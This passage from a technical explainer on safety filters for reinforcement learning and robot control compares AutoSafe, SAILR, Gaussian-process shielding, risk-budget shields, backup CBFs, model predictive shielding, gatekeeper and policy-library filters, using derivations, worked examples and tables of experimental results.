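Cao and colleagues also compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. AutoSafe was the only method with no safety violations on any task. On the quadrotor task, it earned an average reward of 741. The switching filter earned 17.5 with 50 violations, and the closest-action filter earned 132 with 877 violations. However, the closest-action filter's optimisation often had no solution, and Cao and colleagues say more tuning might improve the filter's results.

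AutoSafe's record of no violations depends on keeping part of the safety margin in reserve. For the quadrotor and a walking robot, it gave the backup policy full control once half of the margin was gone. Without this reserve, it averaged one violation per training run on each task. The certified set comes from a linear approximation of the dynamics, so even giving the backup policy full control at the edge of the set doesn't guarantee safety in the real system. Blending also didn't always lead to higher reward. With a reserve of three quarters of the margin, neither filter had violations on the walking robot, but the reward was 1,970 with the switching filter and 1,479 with AutoSafe.

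Another method in the comparison also took a weighted average of the learner's action and a safe one, but chose the weight only to improve task performance. It had a mean of about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor. Averaging with a safe action protects a system only if the weight gives the backup policy full control in time.

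## Can deviation be limited by added risk instead of distance?

A distance limit blocks many harmless actions because it ignores where they lead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposed a filter, SAILR, that limits added risk instead. It overrides the nominal action only if that action's estimated probability of failure exceeds the backup action's by more than a threshold η.

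### How the rule compares actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each step and tries to find a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards. An *action value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and then follows a certain policy. SAILR applies the same idea to failures. Let Q(x, u) be the probability of failure if the system takes action u in state x and follows the backup policy from the next step on. Let V(x) be the probability of failure if it follows the backup policy straight away. The difference is the *advantage* of u:

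A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x).

Because Q and V are risks, a positive advantage means u is more dangerous than the backup action. The filter applies u if A(x, u) is at most η, and otherwise applies the backup action.

These probabilities are discounted, so a failure after t steps counts as γᵗ of a failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 10 steps counts as 0.90 and one after 500 steps as less than 0.01. The discounted risk equals the ordinary probability of failing during a run that has a 1% chance of ending after each step, and so lasts about 100 steps on average. For a car whose filter acts ten times a second, 100 steps take only ten seconds.

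In the earlier example, the car is 5.6 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s. Even if it accelerates at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, full braking can still stop it in time. Both actions therefore have zero risk, and the filter allows the acceleration even though it differs from the backup action by 10 m/s². At 3.8 m from the wall, one more step of coasting would make a crash certain about 0.9 seconds later. Coasting has a discounted risk of about 0.91, so the filter brakes. With exact risks and no noise, it intervenes as late as the perfect filter in this example.

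### Why small additions keep the total small

The advantages along a run add up to the difference in risk between the filtered policy and the backup policy. Suppose the filtered system passes through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Let cₜ be 1 at the step when it fails and 0 at every other step. On average, the advantage of the action at step t is

cₜ + γ·V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ).

Discounting these terms and adding them up gives

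(c₀ + γV(x₁) − V(x₀)) + γ(c₁ + γV(x₂) − V(x₁)) + γ²(c₂ + γV(x₃) − V(x₂)) + …

Every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … − V(x₀). The average of the c terms is the filtered policy's discounted risk of failure, and therefore

risk of the filtered policy = V(x₀) + average of (A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …).

This is the *performance difference lemma*. The filter accepts only actions with an advantage of at most η, and the backup policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. The sum is therefore at most η·(1 + γ + γ² + …), and

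risk of the filtered policy ≤ V(x₀) + η/(1 − γ).

The bound holds for any nominal policy, including one that has just started learning. With η = 0, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup policy. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the filter can add up to 0.1 to the risk, so if the backup policy fails 1% of the time, the filtered policy could fail 11% of the time. The true limit is slightly lower because a system that has already failed can't add more risk. If the backup policy never fails, the limit is η/(1 − γ + η), or about 0.091.

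### When the backup policy would fail too

Many other filters cap the absolute risk, rejecting any action for which Q(x, u) is too high. The table compares a 1% cap with the relative rule at η = 0.1%.

| Backup action's risk | Proposed action's risk | Relative rule | Absolute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | allows | allows |
| 0% | 0.5% | overrides | allows |
| 5% | 4% | allows | overrides |
| 98% | 98% | allows | overrides |

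In the third row, the absolute cap replaces the proposed action with a more dangerous one. The last row could describe a car that is too close to an obstacle for braking to help, with a backup policy that brakes in a straight line. Steering for one step and then braking would still end in a crash, so an absolute cap rejects steering and the car brakes into the obstacle. The relative rule lets the nominal policy keep steering, which may take the car around the obstacle. Wagener and colleagues therefore consider absolute caps too conservative where the backup policy is useless.

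With discounting, the relative rule can still override actions when a crash is certain. Suppose the car is 3 m from the wall at 6 m/s and can't stop in time. Coasting for one step before braking makes the crash happen a tenth of a second earlier, which raises the discounted risk by about 0.009. A filter with η = 0.001 would override the coasting, but one with η = 0.01 would not. The override is useful because braking sooner lowers the impact speed, although the risk estimate doesn't account for impact speed.

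The relative rule also requires less of the backup policy, which needs to be safe only from the states where runs begin. By contrast, *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, caps the predicted violations over a fixed number of steps. Its analysis assumes that the recovery policy provides a safe action with high probability in every state.

### What the filter costs in reward

SAILR uses the filter while it trains the nominal policy. When the filter overrides an action, the backup policy takes control of the robot, but the learning algorithm treats the run as ending there with a reward of −1. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the policy to avoid overrides, and the designer can eventually remove the filter.

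The price is that the filter may keep the learner away from the best policy. Let P be the discounted probability that the filter would override the best policy at some point in a run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An override costs the best policy at most those 100 points and the penalty of 1, so during training it would still earn its original return minus at most 101·P. If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return in training, it loses at most

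(1 + 1/(1 − γ))·P + ε ≤ 2·P/(1 − γ) + ε

compared with the best policy. With P = 1%, the simpler bound on the right gives a loss of at most 2 points out of 100, plus ε. The sharper one gives 1.01 points.

If the best policy never fails, the backup policy is the safest possible and the filter knows the backup policy's exact risks, then the filter never overrides the best policy, as in Oh and colleagues' result for perfect filters. The only remaining loss is the training error. But if the filter would override the best policy in half of all runs, the simpler bound is 100 points, which is uninformative.

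Removing the filter after training also adds ε to the bound on risk. This seriously weakens the bound because ε is measured in points of return. If training falls one point short of the best possible 100, ε is 1 and the bound allows a failure probability of 1. With a larger penalty of 100, the same training error adds only 0.01 to the bound, and the loss from overrides is still at most 200·P. But Wagener and colleagues warn that large penalties can make learning unstable. If the filter stays on, its safety bound doesn't depend on how well training went.

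### The experiments of 2021

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. They compared it with three methods that treat safety as a limit on expected cost, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that restricts each policy update.

A point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but it could go no farther than 2.5 to either side of the centre. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop. One version of SAILR estimated risk with neural networks, another with an exact model, and a third with a model that had half the robot's true mass. All three had fewer unsafe runs in training than the other methods, and the policies they produced, when run without the filter, were safer and earned more reward.

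The second robot, a two-legged runner called half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations in training than the other methods, and its final reward was comparable to CPO's. One version of SAILR, which used a rule that looked only one step ahead, had no violations in training, but its learned policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think this rule rejected every action in some states, so the learner could not find a policy that avoided overrides. The versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe policies.

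The theory doesn't explain all of this success. The neural-network version used η = 0.08 and the planning versions used η = 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the bound η/(1 − γ) is 8 and 20 respectively, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

A more conservative cost function also helped the filters. It rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary, starting 0.5 away for the point robot, instead of counting only failures. When Wagener and colleagues removed this gradual increase, only the filter with the exact model both kept training safe and earned a high reward. The model with half the mass predicted that the robot could stop from top speed in a distance of 1, but it needed 2.

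A later test supports the use of penalties but shows that their weight matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies filters that replace unsafe actions with nearby safe ones. In one comparison, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 reduced the mean number of interventions from 170 to about 1. A weight of 1 reduced it only to 51, and the results varied widely between runs.

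### Shielding with a learned model

Newer filters often learn a model of the dynamics and go back to an absolute cap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the prediction's uncertainty, which is larger where data is sparse.

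After the proposed action, the backup policy must still be able to return the system to a known region and hold it there, as in the earlier test for recoverable states. The filter places an ellipsoid around each predicted state to represent the uncertainty. The action passes if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and at least one lies entirely within the known region.

The filter can calculate these ellipsoids directly, which makes very small tolerances practical. Random simulation would need about 46,000 runs without a failure for each proposed action to confirm, with 99% confidence, that the action's risk is below 1 in 10,000.

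The theorem bounds the probability of failure by adding up a tolerance εₜ for each step. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, the system should stay safe with at least 90% probability. But the ellipsoids are too small to guarantee this in general. They are sized to keep the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at one predicted step below εₜ, while a manoeuvre has many steps and the safe set usually has several boundaries. The theorem also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the predictions are close to normally distributed.

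In ten simulated tasks, the filtered policies had some violations early in training, before the model had enough data to estimate its uncertainty, but none at the end. In seven of the tasks, the method had the highest or joint-highest return among the methods that never violated the constraint.

Filtering greatly reduced performance in a task where a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole. The filtered policy scored 31 points, compared with 65 for a filter that used the exact dynamics. A method that only penalised failures scored 171, but its safety probability was just 81%.

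The filter can score well even when it is too cautious, as it did on a hopping robot. It intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot still earned 1,000 points for not falling over, while CPO earned 1,005 but was safe in only 98% of runs. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method needs better backup policies and larger certified regions for such robots.

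### Dividing a budget of risk

A cap on absolute risk also limits added risk, because the advantage A(x, u) can never exceed Q(x, u). Without discounting, the same cancelling sum therefore gives

total risk ≤ V(x₀) + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

The Gaussian process filter starts inside the region that the backup policy never leaves, so V(x₀) is zero. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns a backup policy by reinforcement learning and allows for the possibility that it fails. The paper's theorem states that the total risk is at most a limit ε if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε and the caps add up to at most ε. But the sum above shows that the initial risk and the caps can together exceed ε.

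Suppose ε is 5%, a run lasts 100 steps and the cap is 0.05% per step. The backup policy has a 4.5% chance of failing at the first step and none afterwards. If the nominal policy then takes a risk of just under 0.05% at each remaining step, the total risk is about 9%. The designer can repair the guarantee by requiring the initial risk plus all the caps to stay within 5%.

Equal caps on each step's risk are usually too cautious, because later steps can't use the risk that a safe step leaves unused. A filter could instead keep a running budget and subtract each action's whole future risk, but it would count the same danger again at later steps. RECREG subtracts only the risk of failing immediately, which can allow too much risk when failures are delayed. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state where a crash five steps later is certain, its immediate risk is zero, so the filter could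 allow it again and again without reducing the budget.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids both errors by giving each possible next state its own budget. States from which the backup policy is more likely to fail get a larger budget, and the average budget over the next states must not exceed the current one. If the nominal action would exceed the budget, the filter chooses at random between it and the backup action. For example, if the nominal action has an expected cost of 1, the backup action has an expected cost of 0 and the budget is 0.5, the filter picks each half the time. Unlike a blending filter, it never applies an action between the two.

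This allocation makes learning harder. RECREG earned more reward on all four tested tasks than ProbShield, an earlier filter that also divides its budget among the next states. On one task, RECREG scored 26 and ProbShield scored 19. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's learner having more choices to make, since it must choose budgets as well as actions.

### Which errors each rule forgives

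An error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the relative rule's decisions. If the filter overestimates every risk by 0.2, the error cancels when it subtracts V(x) from Q(x, u). With the same error, an absolute cap of 0.1 would reject every action.

Errors that differ between actions do not cancel. If each estimate can be wrong by δ, the calculated advantage can be wrong by 2δ, and the bound on added risk becomes

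(η + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0005 can therefore add 0.1 to the risk, as much as a threshold of 0.001 can. The bound for ProSh contains the same term, 2δ/(1 − γ). Such accuracy is hard to reach, because estimating a risk of 1% with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 40,000 simulated runs.

Overestimating the proposed action's risk only makes the filter more cautious, but overestimating the backup action's risk makes dangerous proposals look acceptable by comparison. To guard against this, Wagener and colleagues trained two networks for each risk and used the higher estimate for the proposed action (Q) and the lower estimate for the backup (V).

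The proximity constraint doesn't require predicting what the proposed action would do, but it relies on the backup policy's margin and the Lipschitz constants.

| Error | Added-risk rule | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action's risk too low | May allow a dangerous action | No effect |
| Proposed action's risk too high | Too cautious | No effect |
| Backup policy's risk too low | Too cautious | May allow a dangerous action |
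| Backup policy's risk too high | May allow a dangerous action | Too cautious |
| Lipschitz constant too low | No effect | May allow a dangerous action |
| Lipschitz constant too high | No effect | Too cautious |

The problem in the first row is the main concern when the filter learns its risk estimates from data. A nominal policy that searches for high reward tends to find unusual actions, for which the filter's risk estimates are least reliable. A distance limit keeps the system near the backup policy, where data from that policy is most informative.

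*SEVI* (2026) describes a method for real robots that hands control to a recovery policy when the proposed action looks risky or when too little data supports the risk estimate. It learns the recovery policy from recorded demonstrations, because practising near failure could damage the robot. The data check makes the filter more cautious about unfamiliar actions, including harmless ones, but this restriction can shrink as the robot gathers data. More data would not loosen a distance limit that uses a fixed Lipschitz constant.

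## What is lost when safety is judged by the backup manoeuvre?

Even a filter that sets no limit on how far actions may be from the backup policy can block harmless ones, because it tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the nominal plan is safe.

Suppose a car must never stand still on a level crossing 6 m long. It approaches at 6 m/s, and its backup policy is full braking, which stops it within 3.6 m. Driving over the crossing takes one second and is safe. But once the car is less than 3.6 m from the crossing, braking would leave it standing on the tracks. A filter that requires braking to be safe at every moment therefore always stops the car before the crossing.

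Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The added-risk rule has the same problem, because it evaluates each action by what happens if the backup policy takes over at the next step.

### Three filters and what each one simulates

The three filters that Kim and colleagues compare all need a backup policy, a terminal set and a time limit for reaching that set, as in the earlier test for recoverable states.

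*Backup control barrier functions* (backup CBFs) turn the simulated backup manoeuvre into a barrier function. At each update, the filter

1. simulates the backup policy from the current state up to the time limit;
2. records the safety margin at each moment of the manoeuvre, and the margin by which the manoeuvre ends inside the terminal set;
3. calculates how the current action would change each of these margins;
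4. applies the action nearest to the nominal one that lets no margin fall faster than a permitted rate.

The barrier value h is the smallest of the margins. The result is a closest-action filter. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that the method guarantees an admissible action in the certified set, however limited the system's inputs are.

The filter can check the margins only at intervals, so Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, calculates an extra margin to cover the gaps. This is half the time between checks, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the state can change during the manoeuvre and by the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin. For a car braking from 6 m/s towards a wall, with checks 0.1 seconds apart, the extra margin is 0.39 m.

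*Model predictive shielding* (MPS), described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), is simpler. The filter simulates a single plan that follows the nominal policy for one step and the backup policy after that. If the plan is safe and ends in the terminal set, the filter applies the nominal action. Otherwise it applies the backup action, which is still safe because the previous check covered this case.

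*Gatekeeper* simulates many such plans. Each one follows the nominal policy for a different length of time, up to a search horizon, and then switches to the backup policy. The filter picks the safe plan that follows the nominal policy longest. It can store this plan and follow it for several steps before it searches again. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) stress in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that the filter needs little computation because it only has to simulate trajectories forward.

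| Filter | Simulates | Decides | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | The backup policy, starting now | Which actions keep the backup manoeuvre safe | The nearest of these to the nominal action |
| MPS | One nominal step, then the backup policy | Whether this plan is safe | The nominal or the backup action |
| Gatekeeper | Nominal stretches of many lengths, each followed by the backup policy | The longest safe nominal stretch | The nominal action if there is such a stretch, otherwise the backup action |

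At the level crossing, with ten updates a second, MPS brakes at the first update less than 4.2 m from the tracks. Gatekeeper finds that a car 3.6 m away can drive on for one more second, then brake and stop at the far edge of the crossing. Gatekeeper therefore leaves the nominal action unchanged, and the car gets across. With a search horizon of half a second, it would find no such plan and brake as MPS does.

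Gatekeeper's plan works only if the car does what the simulation predicted. When the car reaches the crossing, it has to keep driving for another 0.4 seconds before it can brake safely. The filter must therefore either simulate the nominal policy in advance or hold the controller to the stored plan. Simulating the policy is easy when it is a planner or a fixed neural network, but not when it is a human driver or a learner that tries random actions. Backup CBFs and MPS need only the nominal action for the current step.

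### Where gatekeeper leaves the nominal action alone

Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper leaves the nominal action unchanged in every state where MPS does. Let Δt be the time between updates, and let V(T) be the set of states from which it is safe to follow the nominal policy for a time T and then the backup policy. The filter-inactive set of MPS is V(Δt). Gatekeeper is inactive in every state that belongs to V(T) for at least one T above zero and up to the search horizon T_H. As long as the search horizon covers at least one update, Δt is one of these times, and therefore

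V(Δt) ⊆ union of all V(T) with 0 < T ≤ T_H.

The level crossing example shows that gatekeeper's set can be larger. The proof assumes that both filters use the same backup policy and time limit, and that gatekeeper runs a new search in the state being compared. It also compares the filters one state at a time. Over a whole run, they take the system through different states, so the theorem alone doesn't show which filter intervenes less often.

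The result for backup CBFs is weaker, because it covers only the interior of their filter-inactive set. At an interior state, the backup CBF leaves the nominal action unchanged both there and in all nearby certified states. For a short time, the filtered system therefore moves exactly as it would under the nominal policy alone. The filter keeps the system in the certified set, so the backup manoeuvre still works at the end of that time. It is therefore safe to follow the nominal policy for that time and then switch to the backup policy, and gatekeeper accepts this plan.

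At a boundary point, there may be no such stretch of time. Suppose a robot is moving along the edge of its safe area, and its nominal policy is just beginning to steer outwards. The robot is still moving parallel to the edge, so its margin isn't shrinking and the barrier condition holds. The backup CBF leaves the action unchanged at this instant and starts correcting immediately afterwards. Gatekeeper intervenes at once, because following the nominal policy for any length of time, however short, would take the robot over the edge. In practice, gatekeeper tests only whole multiples of the update interval, so it can also reject states in which the nominal policy is safe for less than one interval.

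### The comparison of 2026

Kim and colleagues first simulated a vehicle moving in a plane (a double integrator) that could accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² along each axis and had to pass a round obstacle. The nominal policy follows a line on one side of the obstacle, while the backup policy heads for a line on the other side, so the obstacle often blocks the backup path. Backup CBFs and MPS rejected many states that gatekeeper accepted, even though the vehicle could have continued safely from them by switching to the backup policy later.

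The other two simulations tested whole tasks:

| | Backup CBF | MPS | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: nominal control kept | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: goal reached | No | No | Yes |
| Corridor: computation per update | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Highway: nominal control kept | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: goal reached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computation per update | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

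In the corridor, an obstacle as wide as the passage repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy takes the robot into a side pocket. With backup CBFs and MPS, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it sheltered there during the first pass and left once it could safely follow a longer nominal stretch and then switch to the backup policy.

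On the highway, the car's own lane is clear, but the backup policy crosses a lane with a moving obstacle to reach an empty lane beyond it. Backup CBFs and MPS began this manoeuvre even though the car could have stayed in its own lane.

Gatekeeper's search in the corridor covers ten seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 100 plans, which explains the longer computation. The plans don't depend on each other, so they can be simulated in parallel, which cut the time to 1.3 ms. On the highway the search was short even without parallel simulation, because it starts with the longest plan, which was safe every time.

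These figures are averages over only five simulated trials per scenario. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The scenarios favour gatekeeper because the nominal plan is safe in each of them and the backup manoeuvre is awkward. Its advantage over MPS in any given state follows from the theorem and does not depend on these trials, but it would be smaller with a better backup policy.

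Comparing filters by the share of time under nominal control also puts backup CBFs at a disadvantage, because they can correct an action slightly, while the other two filters replace the whole action whenever they intervene. Gurriet compares filters by the actions they permit at the border of the certified set, and so considers simple switching to the backup policy fairly intrusive in practice.

### How a poor backup policy shrinks the certified set

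The MPS test would allow every safe action if the backup policy could recover from every state in the viability kernel. At the level crossing, such a policy would either brake or drive on and brake later, depending on which works. The test is too cautious because the actual backup policy cannot recover from some states in the kernel, so the test rejects safe actions that lead to them.

Gurriet studied the gap on an inverted pendulum with a limited motor. The backup policy pushed the pendulum back in proportion to its angle and speed. Stronger pushes and longer simulations generally gave a larger certified set.

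The best possible backup policy recovers from every state where some sequence of inputs reaches the terminal set in time without leaving the safe set. No other backup policy can certify a larger set with the same terminal set and time limit, because a policy can only recover from a state if such a sequence exists.

This policy is hard to use directly because it requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem repeatedly along each simulated manoeuvre. Backup CBFs also require a backup policy that varies smoothly with the state, which optimal policies rarely do. Gurriet instead solved the problem in advance for a grid of 200 by 200 states and trained a small neural network to imitate the solutions. The network preserved most of the optimal policy's certified set. Its errors don't endanger the guarantee, because the filter simulates the network's own actions, and a poor imitation only makes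 the certified set smaller.

A grid this fine is practical for a pendulum, which has two state variables, but with four it would have 1.6 billion points. However, when Chen and colleagues compared backup policies with other ways of calculating certified sets, they found that a good backup policy gave a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems.

### Several policies at once

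A backup policy may work well in some states and be useless in others. For the vehicle passing the round obstacle, stopping works from some positions, and swerving left or right works from others. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates a library of policies at each update, including the nominal policy.

The filter discards every policy whose simulated path would violate the safety requirement. For each remaining policy, it calculates which actions the barrier condition allows, and it selects the policy that allows the widest choice. It then applies the allowed action nearest to the nominal one. The certified set is the union of the sets that the individual policies would give, though only over the simulated time.

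Including the nominal policy among the backup policies lets a safe nominal plan count as evidence of its own safety. The filter may still change the nominal action, because another policy may allow a wider choice of actions overall but exclude the nominal one.

How large must the library be? Suppose some path keeps at least 0.5 m away from every obstacle. If, for every path the robot could take, the library contains one that stays within 0.4 m of it, then at least one path in the library keeps a distance of 0.1 m or more. In general, a library with gaps of at most δ is sufficient if

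δ < clearance / L_h,

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin. This constant appears only in the analysis, so overestimating it doesn't make the filter more cautious, as it does with the proximity constraint.

The table shows the number of successful runs out of 100 in four simulated tests. The filters in the two library columns use the same policies, but one selects the policy that allows the action nearest to the nominal one, while the other selects the policy that allows the widest choice of actions. For the icy highway, the table gives each single-policy filter's best result from three backup policies.

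| Test | MPS | Gatekeeper | Backup CBF | Library, nearest action | Library, widest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridors | 4 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 86 |
| Icy highway | 27 | 24 | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Drone in a warehouse | 23 | 32 | 26 | 18 | 100 |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles | 0 | 0 | 85 | 84 | 100 |

In the hospital, stretchers fill the corridor and move faster than the robot, so stopping and retreating both fail and the robot has to enter a side room. The library contained policies for entering rooms, but the filters with a single backup policy could only retrace the robot's path. Part of their disadvantage therefore came from that manoeuvre rather than from the filter itself.

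The two library versions differ only in how they select a policy. Choosing the smallest change at each moment kept the robot on its route until it had no time left to enter a room. A filter that interferes as little as possible now can therefore cause a failure later. But the library isn't always the reason for success. In the last test, the same kind of filter succeeded in 99 runs with just one policy.

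Gatekeeper also did much worse than backup CBFs on the icy highway and in the last test, because newly detected ice or obstacles made the backup manoeuvre invalid after the filter had relied on it. Backup CBFs probably did better because they start correcting earlier and have some margin left when conditions change, whereas gatekeeper and MPS intervene only when the last safe plan is about to disappear. The freedom gatekeeper gives the nominal policy is safest when the filter can predict the surroundings well.

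The library takes relatively little computation. In the warehouse, increasing it from 6 to 66 policies reduced the failures from 8 to none and raised the time per update from 13.5 to 23.4 ms. Gatekeeper took 2.8 ms and the backup CBF took 97 ms. On a real drone flying among virtual obstacles, the onboard computer took about 32 ms per update with 20 policies.

The main drawback is a weaker guarantee. The policies in the library need not lead to a terminal set, so a safe simulation guarantees safety only for the simulated time, which ranged from 0.75 to 7.2 seconds in these tests. A car coasting at 6 m/s towards a wall 3.3 m away would pass a half-second simulation, although it can no longer stop in time. If no policy qualifies, the filter applies the one with the largest margin, with no guarantee of safety.

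Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove lasting safety for fixed dynamics and constraints, provided that every policy in the library is a true backup policy with a valid barrier function. A nominal policy usually isn't, so the theorem usually doesn't cover a library that includes one, even though including it lets the filter evaluate the nominal plan directly.

### A manoeuvre before the backup

A heavy lorry needs a long gap to the car in front if its only backup policy is to brake. If it may change lanes first and then brake, it can safely follow much more closely, as long as the next lane is free. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to drones. The drone's backup is a manoeuvre of fixed length, followed by a short transition to the ordinary backup policy, which brings the drone to a hover.

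Adding a manoeuvre never shrinks the certified set, because the filter can always skip the manoeuvre and use the ordinary backup policy. The theorem states that the new set is strictly larger, but its proof shows only that it is at least as large, and a useless manoeuvre leaves the set unchanged.

Singletary and colleagues tried two backup manoeuvres. "Carry on" continues the pilot's current command for a while before stopping. This is much like a nominal stretch in gatekeeper, but it doesn't require predicting what the pilot will do next. "Evade" moves the drone out of the way before it stops.

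When two drones fly towards each other and their only backup manoeuvre is to stop, they end up hovering face to face in a deadlock. They can pass if one evades while the other carries on. Singletary and colleagues showed this in simulation and then with two real drones, which evaded sideways instead of upwards so that the airflow from one wouldn't disturb the other.

The filter runs 100 times a second on a microcontroller. It saves computation by blending the pilot's command with the backup action and by testing only one manoeuvre per update, so it may take several updates to find one that works. Coordination is more demanding because each drone must know the other's state and current manoeuvre. A plan that is safe if the other drone stops may lead to a collision if that drone carries on.

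### Backup plans recomputed at every step

A *predictive safety filter* plans a new route to the terminal set at each step instead of following a fixed backup policy. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), an optimiser searches for a sequence of N inputs that satisfies all constraints and brings the system into the terminal set. It chooses the sequence whose first input is nearest to the one the learning algorithm requested, and the filter applies that first input. If a safe plan can begin with the requested input, the filter leaves it unchanged.

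When the optimiser finds no new full-length plan, the rest of the previous plan is still available. The filter can shorten the horizon one step at a time until the system reaches the terminal set, where a known safe controller takes over.

With an exact model, this filter certifies the same states as the best backup policy with the same terminal set and time limit. At the level crossing, driving on for one second and then braking to a stop takes 2.2 seconds, so a horizon of 2.5 seconds is long enough to find this plan. Unlike gatekeeper, the filter doesn't need to predict what the nominal policy will propose next, because it can replace any later proposal that would stop the car on the tracks.

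This requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step. Agrawal and Panagou point out that such problems can take a lot of computation and that a solver can fail without warning, which is one reason gatekeeper only runs simulations.

Using a learned model makes the filter more cautious still, because the plan must leave room for prediction errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten every limit a little more at each step of the plan. In their simulated example, a controller learned to swing up a pendulum without overshooting the top by more than 5 degrees. With their settings, the 20th step of the plan had to stay within 62% of each limit. The controller succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, without violating a constraint.

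The theorem guarantees that any amount of tightening can tolerate a small enough model error, but it doesn't give a threshold. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the settings by running random simulations. The failure probability therefore depends on a bound on the model's error that the designer has to supply and check.

Dynamic MPS uses planning more sparingly. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the filter tests the nominal action with the ordinary backup policy, as MPS does. If the action fails, a local planner looks for a replacement that serves the task and visits only states from which the backup policy can recover. A robot that would have stopped may then drive around the obstacle instead. This makes interventions less disruptive, but the test still rejects the same nominal actions in the same states as it does in MPS.

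### Learned backup policies

Reinforcement learning can search for a better backup policy without a grid. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a policy that receives a reward of βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if it safely reaches the terminal set after N steps. It receives nothing if it violates a constraint first. The policy therefore learns to reach the terminal set quickly, which lets it get there within the time limit from more states. A simple controller with a proof of safety takes over inside the terminal set.

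In a simulated lane-keeping task, replacing a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one increased the certified set from 0.23 to 0.33 on the scale Yun and colleagues use. The vehicle's average sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 m because the filter let it steer closer to the edge of the lane. With a longer time limit, the learned policy covered 98% of the largest possible set on the cross-section they examined.

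In the second task, a quadrotor flew a vertical loop under a low ceiling. The backup policy could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%, and from 69.3% of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5%. The position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 m. None of the 10,000 test runs in either task violated a constraint.

Training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the quadrotor. Training the task policy with the filter in place took another 4 hours for the vehicle and 13 for the quadrotor, but safety doesn't depend on that stage. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training the quadrotor's task policy, every run was still safe, though the tracking errors were 41 to 45% larger.

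Yun and colleagues also proved that the filter does not reduce the achievable reward if it allows every action that at least one optimal safe policy takes. A larger certified set makes this more likely but can't ensure it, since the barrier conditions may still exclude some safe actions. The proof requires an exact, noise-free model of the dynamics, and both tasks were simulations that met this requirement.

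## How many safe actions does a stronger guarantee cost?

A safety filter can err by accepting a dangerous action or by refusing a safe one. For the proximity constraint, a formula links the two errors. Each halving of the failure bound shrinks the radius by a fixed amount. No such formula exists for a filter that works from camera images, but researchers can measure the trade-off by fixing the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions that the filter may accept, and counting how many safe actions it refuses.

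*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does this for a simulated robot with a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict the results of the robot's actions. The model's *encoder* compresses camera images and sensor readings into a list of numbers called the *latent*. The filter receives only the latent and the proposed action. As in model predictive shielding, an action is safe if the backup policy can still recover after it, and any other action is a *hazard*. Without the true state, the filter can't simulate the backup manoeuvre, so a trained classifier gives each action a danger score. If the score reaches a threshold, the backup policy takes over.

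### Setting the threshold

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using hazards that the classifier was not trained on. Suppose a designer has 99 of them and tolerates a miss rate of 2%. The designer sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score takes one of the lowest two places, which has a probability of 2%.

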